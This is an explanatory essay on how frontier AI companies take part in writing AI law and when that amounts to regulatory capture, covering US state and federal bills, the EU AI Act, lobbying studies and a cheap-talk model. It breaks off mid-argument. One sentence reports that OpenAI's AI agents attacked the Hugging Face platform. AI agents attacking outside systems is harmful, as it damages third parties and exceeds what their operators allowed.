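# What frontier AI developers owe the public when they help write their own regulation

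## How frontier developers take part in making AI law

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the clearest cases. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia also train large models, though Nvidia earns its money mainly by selling the chips the others train on. Since about 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have been writing rules aimed specifically at these companies, and the companies have taken part by testifying at hearings, suggesting wording, commenting on drafts, and paying for lobbyists and campaigns.

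Few companies qualify as frontier developers because the work costs so much, so lawmakers tend to define the group by computing power and money. One US bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and sorts their developers into three tiers. Any entity that has trained such a model, or started to, falls into the lowest tier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Over the past 36 months, a "large" developer and its affiliates have also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, referred to "the handful of companies" at the frontier in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan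 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The small number of frontier developers matters for lawmaking. A food inspector can compare thousands of kitchens, but someone who wants to know how a frontier model behaved during training, or what went wrong in a test, has only a few places to ask. Apart from some outside evaluators whom the companies let in, everyone who can answer works for a company with a stake in the answer.

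### The laws at stake

California made the first attempt, which failed. The state legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state attorney general sue over serious harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used.

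A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, has much the same content. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

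Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, a duty with no counterpart in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not apply until 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws together already work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country.

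The main dispute in Washington is whether states should keep regulating AI. Under the US constitution, Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. A federal rule can be a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they cannot. Developers usually want a ceiling, arguing that one rulebook is easier to follow than fifty. Opponents reply that states have acted while Congress has not, and that a weak ceiling is worse than none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

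The Great American AI Act was the next serious attempt. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in early June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text circulated for comment before formal introduction. It ran to 269 pages (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). Some of its transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53, as Bullock (2026) pointed out in *Congress Should Do Something*. It added audits by federally licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, and a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance as written because a court would probably read that phrase to cover much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock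 would have considered it reasonable to give up those three laws in exchange for a stronger federal version.

The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced on 23 July, moves towards that bargain. The only new state duties it would bar are those on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation at all times to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, as well as whether they followed their own plan. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 under a final one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible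 Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still displaces state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill was still pending before two House committees in September, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026). A separate Senate draft that month would have created a duty of care for AI companies, given the federal government the power to block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

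The European Union already has a binding statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers following a year later. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains these duties in detail, with comments from companies and others. Companies may sign it as one way to show that they comply.

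### From idea to enforcement

Before anyone drafts a bill, a lawmaker has to decide that the problem deserves one, and companies influence that decision by what they reveal. Rep. Lori Trahan has written that Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, moved her to support federal legislation. In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and leaders and researchers at AI companies had warned of worse, she and nine colleagues pressed House leaders to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). At this stage, a company can share test results, accounts of incidents and forecasts, but it can also withhold them or argue that Congress should address something else first.

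In drafting, small choices of wording determine who has to do what. The June draft defined a "large developer" as one with $500 million of revenue in the previous year. The July bill replaced this with the lower revenue figure and the $1 billion of spending. A young company that earns little but spends enormously on training would fall outside the June definition but within the July one. Few congressional offices employ anyone who could work out such effects unaided, so a company's engineers and lawyers can help by offering definitions, cost estimates, warnings that a clause will not work, or replacement clauses. Some companies go further, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it circulated a whole bill of its own.

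Much of this happens through lobbying, in which a company, or someone it pays, contacts officials directly to influence law or policy. Lobbying is legal, and US federal law requires lobbyists above certain thresholds of time and money to register and file quarterly reports. The reports list the issues, the chambers or agencies contacted and the sums involved, but not what the lobbyist asked for. Companies also act through trade associations, which they fund jointly to speak for an industry, and individual members do not have to put their own names to an association's objections. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, welcomed the June draft in general but told Roll Call that it wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime", which it thought threatened trade secrets.

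After a bill is introduced, it goes to a committee, whose members hold hearings and vote on changes. Companies send witnesses, answer technical questions, and may ask for amendments or delay. A company that opposes a bill has an easier task than one that supports it, because most bills die without a vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

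Lawmakers can start amending a bill well before the committee meets. Obernolte and Trahan published their June text to collect objections, and Representative Scott Peters credited the improvements in the July bill to "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates". Trahan's office also counted unnamed "industry stakeholders" among the bill's supporters. An outsider can compare the two texts and see that the preemption clause shrank, but neither the press release that introduced the bill nor the official summary identifies who requested a particular change or what they gave up in return.

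A governor or president then signs or vetoes the bill, and companies lobby them directly. In August 2024, Anthropic wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047, after amendments, probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The terms may still be negotiated at this stage. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53.

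The statute leaves much for an agency to decide. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The agency would have to publish its proposals and consider written comments from the public before finishing the rules. Anyone may comment, but a company with its own test data can say much more than a citizen can about whether a proposed requirement is feasible. Developers would also have a continuing reason to lobby the agency, because the Act lets the Under Secretary raise the computing and money thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, only a new act of Congress could bring those models back within the definition.

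This stage gets little press coverage, but it may matter more than the vote. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. A federal agency could demand more if it had power over the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of such documents, as the June draft proposed.

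The last step is the audit, for which the company supplies the records and, under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, hires the auditor. Bullock expects auditors who depend on their clients for fees to compete to cause the least trouble, unless a regulator can set standards and revoke licences. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by forbidding a developer and its compliance auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, requiring verification organisations to disclose their funding, and ordering a yearly report to Congress on their independence. Rep. Lori Trahan's office defends the use of private bodies, arguing that they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026).

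### What the companies say they want

Developers' public positions range from opposing most new rules to asking for mandatory testing, and several have changed. Nvidia has opposed limits on chip exports, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. Meta opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Google also opposed SB 1047 and in 2025 asked the White House for federal preemption, but it signed the EU code. Microsoft signed the code too, and in 2023 it proposed that governments license the most capable models. That same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license and test such models. By March 2025 the company was asking for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, opposed the ten-year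 moratorium, and has argued since 2024 that the law should require testing by outside bodies.

A developer can have good commercial reasons to want a law, so this list should not be read as a ranking from selfish to public-spirited. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock notes that the company got no due process. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and would put the burden of justifying them on the government. The section that creates this new government power therefore also gives companies a new protection. A developer that lobbied for it might be serving the public, itself or both.

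When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he blamed the lack of a federal one on politicians "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", Capitol News Illinois reported. Yet the Illinois law also depends on what developers disclose about their own models. Lawmakers need the expertise of frontier AI companies to write sensible rules, and those rules will bind the same companies. It is hard to say when the companies' advice informs the law rather than skewing it in their favor, and what they owe the public while giving it.

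## What regulatory capture is, and what it is not

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. In debates over AI law, people use the term for two opposite complaints. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) also reports Governor Pritzker's complaint about captive politicians in Washington, which was about the lack of a federal law. Critics of AI safety laws more often complain about existing laws, which they think the largest developers support to hold back smaller rivals. Either complaint could be true in a particular case, so a useful definition has to cover both without condemning every law that a company likes or every duty that it escapes.

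### From entry barriers to missing rules

The theory of regulatory capture first focused on barriers against rivals. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that regulation is generally something an industry acquires, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can do things for firms that they cannot do for themselves, above all forbid newcomers to enter the market. Stigler's standard examples were occupational licensing, which gives people already in a trade a say in how hard it is to join, and state limits on truck weight, which helped railways by making it harder for trucks to compete for freight. On this theory, any rule is suspect simply because it exists, and the natural remedy is repeal.

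Later writers widened the idea. In a 2006 review of the research, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of capture, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agency that is supposed to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state intervention of any kind. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process, or its result, in which regulation repeatedly departs from the public interest to serve the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition covers legislatures as well as agencies. It also covers what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which the public would be better off keeping a rule but firms get it softened, ignored or abolished.

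Carpenter and Moss think most of the capture that has alarmed people in recent decades is corrosive. They mention preemption as one of its tools. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions. A weak federal ceiling on state AI laws could likewise be capture, even though it would be a new statute.

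Firms can bring about such outcomes by offering officials something of value, threatening them with political or legal retaliation, or changing how they think. The legal scholar James Kwak calls the last of these cultural capture. After long contact with an industry, officials adopt its assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing, and find it hard to imagine another approach. Carpenter and Moss suspect that cultural capture lends itself more to deregulation than to entry barriers, because every firm in an industry can repeat a message about lower costs, while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. But they do not count a general change in intellectual fashion as cultural capture. Anyone who alleges it has to show that firms deliberately worked to change prevailing opinion for their own benefit, and that the public lost by it.

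*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a shorter test for AI policy. It defines capture as a policy outcome that both contravenes the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This test does not require intent, so it is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's.

### Influence, agreement, corruption and error

Suppose a company's engineer tells a committee that a clause would force developers to publish details useful to hackers, and the committee rewrites it. The company has influenced the law, but the public is better off, so this is not capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the technical knowledge. But a company could also use such a meeting for information capture, in which it controls or selects the information policymakers rely on, or floods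 them with it. Knowing that a meeting took place is not enough to tell which happened.

A company and the public may also want the same law. OpenAI has backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. The bills would create a framework for independent safety assessments, set standards for AI auditors, protect children who use companion chatbots, and require screening against biological threats. OpenAI's support suggests that the company can accept these rules and may even profit from them, but it isn't evidence that they would leave Californians worse off.

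Corruption depends on how someone gets a decision, whereas capture also depends on what the decision does to the public. An official who takes a bribe to speed up a harmless permit is corrupt, though the policy may be sound. An honest official can also write a bad rule after hearing from only one side. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper opposed to a central AI regulator, likewise says that capture need not involve a corrupt process.

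Lawmakers also make mistakes without industry influence. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, which could leave a gap if dangerous models later fell below them. That gap would be an ordinary error if the drafters had failed to foresee it, but capture if developers had foreseen it and secured the wording for that reason. Because the statute's text would be the same either way, a critic would need evidence of how the clause came to be included.

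### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss set out three things that a claim of capture should establish:

1. A "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning an explicit account of what would serve the public that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

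Most accusations of capture don't establish what the industry did. The accuser shows that a company had a motive or that it benefited, and leaves the reader to infer the rest. Stigler defended roughly this inference, arguing that one should deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects. But the economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Showing that somebody gained therefore isn't enough to distinguish a captured law from a good one.

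A dispute over cotton dust shows how the mistake happens. The US workplace safety agency limited the dust that textile workers could breathe, and large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi concluded that these firms presumably valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have survived for other reasons, including inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, and broad public support. The firms' silence was consistent with capture and with all of these other explanations.

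In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take the railways' view and would shield them from harsher laws. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected. Testing his prediction would require examining the commission's decisions.

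Statistical work has a similar weakness. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that several generations of researchers have found correlations between official decisions and what industry wants, but that few have ruled out other explanations. Officials may be representing a legitimate interest or giving reasonable weight to some feature of the firms, or the industry's interest and the public's may coincide on some issues.

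How bad the capture is also affects the remedy. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. They call it weak when industry influence has reduced a regulation's benefits but the public is still better off with it than without it. Proof that developers had watered down SB 53, California's transparency law, against the public interest would not by itself justify repeal. The law might still be better than nothing, and then it would make more sense to strengthen it.

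Not everyone finds this standard practical. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases, but they think false accusations are more common. Some legal scholars would reverse the burden of proof and presume capture when an agency consistently adopts what regulated firms propose.

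The right burden of proof depends on the decision being made. Anyone who says that a company has captured a law is making an accusation and should have the evidence for it. A legislator who wants a second opinion on a developer's advice needs only a reason to think the advice could be skewed, because seeking one accuses nobody.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, including one group interview, in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewees looked at a table of ways industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI at the time.

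| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and collaborations that influence research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing the favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical expertise or prestige | 7 |
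| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying or disrupting official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. There was little to capture yet, since no US authority was enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry would secure weak rules or none, which is the corrosive kind of capture. They also disagreed about what the rules should achieve. Together they named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Without some agreement on what the public interest is, two observers could disagree about whether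 the same law departs from it.

The table shows the number of interviews in which experts treated a channel as important. It does not show how often companies used that channel or whether doing so changed any law. The sample was small and not random, so 15 out of 17 does not mean that 88% of experts agree. Company staff might also have described some of the same meetings as technical help. The interviews also predate the frontier AI laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois.

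A later paper, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), used news reports instead. It drew up a list of 27 established patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles from around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act, and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 instances. The most common types were "narrative capture", chiefly claims that regulation stifles innovation and is red tape, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

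This is a useful catalogue of conduct, but it doesn't show that each of the 249 instances led to a captured policy. A company that says regulation will slow innovation is making an argument that may be correct. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing any policymaker. The count also depends on what journalists chose to cover, and big political events attract stories about lobbying. The researchers also had no comparison that could show what the EU AI Act would have looked like without the companies' efforts. One of them said in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of political power, though the first "certainly seems to hint at" the second.

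Together, the two studies give good evidence that AI companies try to influence policy in many ways, but neither identifies an AI law that meets all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

### Do safety rules protect the leading developers?

The charge that developers support safety laws to protect themselves is Stigler's theory applied to AI. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Safety rules carry fixed costs. An audit or a reporting team costs a small developer almost as much as a giant one, so it takes a larger share of the small one's budget.
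2. The leading developers already do much of what the rules require. A mandate therefore costs them little and their rivals more.
3. A few large companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby. Consumers each have too little at stake to bother, and companies that do not exist yet cannot lobby at all.
4. The leading developers therefore get rules that suit them, with safety as the public justification.
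5. Competition suffers, and the public loses more from this than it gains in safety.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), law professor Dickinson argues that legislators panic about new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, and write special rules that end up entrenching the largest firms. The benefits of these rules go to a few companies while the costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so "the Googles and Facebooks of the world" are likely to write the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rely instead on general law, such as contract and liability for harm, which courts can adapt case by case.

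Others direct the charge at Anthropic specifically. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating.

Economists call the alliance that the fourth step describes "bootleggers and Baptists". Bruce Yandle coined the term in 1983, after the two groups that gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned openly for the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day. In the AI version, researchers who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers.

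A single company can play both parts. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that OpenAI's latest request concerning SB 53 might both help prevent a catastrophe and protect the company's lead by hindering competitors. But Yandle's story only explains how a law can attract support from people with different motives. We can't tell from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday closing was good for the public, because that depended on how it affected drinkers, shopkeepers and everyone else.

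Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2026 that critics misapply the idea of regulatory capture to AI. His company supports safety legislation, which gives him an obvious stake in that conclusion, so the reply to critics has to be based on how the rules work.

The argument from fixed costs is weakest when applied to small companies. The audit duties in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers with large revenues or budgets, so a start-up that trains modest models falls outside both. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. The cost of training already keeps most companies out, and an audit adds little to it.

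The argument is stronger for a challenger just above the threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act brought in young companies that spend heavily, and these are the most likely to catch up with the leaders. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they don't need to invest more in compliance while competitors have to match them. This motive is plausible, so lawmakers have reason to ask smaller rivals what a requirement would cost them.

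The type of rule matters more than its cost. If a developer needs a licence to train or release a model, an official can keep it out of the market, however much money it has. Stigler had this sort of power in mind. Sam Altman and Microsoft proposed licensing in 2023, and the entrenchment charge fits those proposals much better than it fits the three state laws passed since, none of which requires a licence.

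Google, Meta and OpenAI also all opposed SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill of 2024. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that incumbents as a group want regulation for their own protection, although one company could still seek a rule that hurts the others. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One of those experts said that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had not commercialised their products. That was in early 2024, and the reason no longer applies because several developers now earn billions.

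The final step, that the public loses on balance, depends on how likely and how severe the harms from AI are. People who agree on every fact about lobbying can still disagree about this. A rule that makes the market somewhat less competitive may be worth having if it also makes a catastrophe appreciably less likely, but it may do more harm than good if the danger is remote.

Other industries may also want to capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the entrenched interests that AI could threaten. These industries might use a regulator to keep AI out of their markets, which would harm AI developers and their customers. Companies can also use accusations of capture as a lobbying tool. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture,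 and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and opposes what it calls misguided regulation.

### One case of too much regulation and one of too little

American airline regulation is perhaps the best-known case of rules that kept competitors out. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Over the next four decades it admitted no new major carriers. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which the board did not regulate, charged much less for trips of similar length. Congress deregulated fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the board.

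A simple model of the public interest here is that passengers should be able to fly safely at the lowest price that competition allows. Someone could contest the model, for instance by arguing that high fares on busy routes paid for service to small towns, but the comparison with California and Texas solidly supports it. The policy also plainly favoured the established airlines. In 1975 Donald Baker of the Justice Department told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to benefit the companies they oversaw.

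The case for capture is weakest on the airlines' own role. Baker described how agencies behaved, which leaves open how much of the board's conduct the airlines caused. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closest to meeting their standard, but they find the proof of industry action and intent "elusive". The case is a strong candidate for capture under the shorter test from Wei and colleagues, though that test also requires evidence that the airlines' influence produced the result.

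Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026, is an example of too little regulation. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Wired* reported that OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). The company confirmed its support and said that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

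The shield would have mattered most to a developer that was merely careless. Under ordinary liability law, people can often recover damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care, and for some unusually dangerous activities they don't have to prove fault. SB 3444 would have removed those claims for the largest disasters. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, said the bill set the bar "very low", and Gabriel Weil, who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, called its approach "pretty indefensible". The bill required a public safety plan, but Munis found no measure to enforce it.

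Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reporting with liability for certain harms to children. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, neither Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 nor OpenAI's support for it proves whether the bill was good. The bill's content is better evidence. Victims would have lost a remedy, and developers would have lost part of their financial reason to be careful, in return for documents that nobody could make developers honour. Dickinson's argument for relying on general law also counts against SB 3444, because the bill would have given one industry an exemption from general law.

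There is a good case that SB 3444 would have harmed the public, and OpenAI openly supported the bill. But it was still in committee in April, and in May the legislature instead passed SB 315, the audit law (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026), with broad support (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Policy did not shift in the direction OpenAI had backed, so Illinois was not captured, and OpenAI at most supported a failed attempt at capture.

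Even if the bill had passed, a critic would still have had to show that OpenAI's influence was a cause. A good place to start would have been the clause that treated a developer as compliant if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had asked California for something similar the previous August, in a letter from its chief global affairs officer to Governor Newsom headed *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). The resemblance is worth investigating, but Cunningham could have reached the same idea independently or taken it from someone else. Drafts and correspondence from the senator's office could settle the matter, but the official bill history contains neither.

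## When lawmakers can learn from an interested expert

A frontier developer knows things about its models that a lawmaker does not, such as how a model behaved in testing, what a safeguard costs, or how close the next model is to some dangerous ability. The lawmaker could resolve this information asymmetry by asking the developer, if the developer wanted the same law as the public. But a developer often gains from giving one answer rather than another, and the lawmaker can't tell whether the answer is honest.

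Lawmakers can learn from a developer even when it has a stake in the rules. Economists have worked out how much a decision maker can learn from such an adviser. It depends mainly on how far apart their aims are and whether anyone can check what the adviser says.

### How much a developer's word is worth

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice that nobody can check. Economists call such advice "cheap talk" because the adviser faces no direct penalty for anything they say.

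Suppose a new type of AI model carries a risk θ (theta) between 0 and 1. The developer knows θ, while the lawmaker knows only that every value is equally likely. The lawmaker wants the strictness of the law to equal θ. The developer also wants stricter rules for riskier models, but always prefers somewhat laxer rules than the lawmaker does, at θ − b, where b is the developer's bias and is known to both sides. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the law's actual strictness and the strictness that side wants.

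If b = 0.1 and the true risk is 0.6, the developer wants strictness of 0.5. If the lawmaker believed every figure, the developer would report a risk of 0.5. A lawmaker who expected this would add 0.1 to each report, so the developer would report 0.4 instead. Each larger correction would lead the developer to lower its report again, so no exact figure is credible.

A vaguer statement can be. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with a dividing line at x. A lawmaker who hears "low" knows that θ lies between 0 and x and does best by choosing the middle of that range, x/2. After "high", the best choice is (1 + x)/2. For the messages to be honest, a developer whose risk is exactly x must be indifferent between them, or developers near the line would send the wrong one. That developer wants x − b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two levels of strictness:

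x − b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + ¼

Solving this gives x = ½ + 2b. With b = 0.1, the line falls at 0.7, and the lawmaker sets strictness at 0.35 after hearing "low" and 0.85 after hearing "high". A developer with a risk of 0.6 wants strictness of 0.5, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "low". One with a risk of 0.8 wants 0.7, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "high".

The two sides cannot use a third message. The same reasoning shows that each range must be 4b shorter than the one below it, as 0.3 is 0.4 shorter than 0.7. With three ranges, the shortest would have length ⅓ − 4b, which is above zero only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083, and here b is 0.1.

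Even with only two possible messages, the developer's advice reduces the lawmaker's expected squared error by more than 60%. When θ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length L, choosing the middle gives an expected squared error of L²/12. Without advice, the range has length 1, so the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With advice, the range has length 0.7 seven times in ten and length 0.3 otherwise, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.031.

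As the bias grows, the dividing line moves up. At b = 0.25 it reaches 1, so the developer would say "low" whatever the risk. At that bias or higher, nothing the developer says is credible, and the lawmaker always sets strictness at 0.5. The same happens if the developer wants the weakest possible law however dangerous its model is. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that in the extreme case, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk is worth no more than babbling.

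In the model, a lawmaker learns more from a developer's admission of danger than from its reassurance, because "high" narrows the risk to a range of 0.3, while "low" leaves a range of 0.7. This reverses if the developer wants a stricter law than the public needs, perhaps to burden its rivals. With a bias of 0.1 in that direction, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the warning becomes the vaguer message. People who disagree about whether to trust Anthropic's warnings are partly disagreeing about whether the company wants a stricter or a looser law than the public needs.

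Mistrust also hurts the developer. If the lawmaker could rely on exact reports, the developer's loss would be b², or 0.01. With only two credible messages, its expected loss is about 0.041. A developer with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to make its claims checkable.

The model simplifies real lawmaking, where lawmakers don't know b, a bill has many provisions, and companies that expect to return next year have reputations to protect. But it does explain why a lawmaker can reasonably take a developer's broad warning seriously while doubting its exact estimate of what a rule would cost.

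### Evidence that someone can check

The economist Navin Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* that, at the opposite extreme from cheap talk, an adviser can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because the receiver can verify whatever the adviser shows.

Withholding information may do an adviser little good if the legislator knows it exists and it can be verified. Suppose several developers each have a safety test score that an auditor could confirm, and a legislator knows that the scores exist. The developer with the best score publishes it. The legislator then judges the silent developers by the average of the remaining scores. The best of them scored above that average, so it publishes too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score is left, with nothing to gain by publishing. The legislator can therefore infer that a silent developer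 scored badly.

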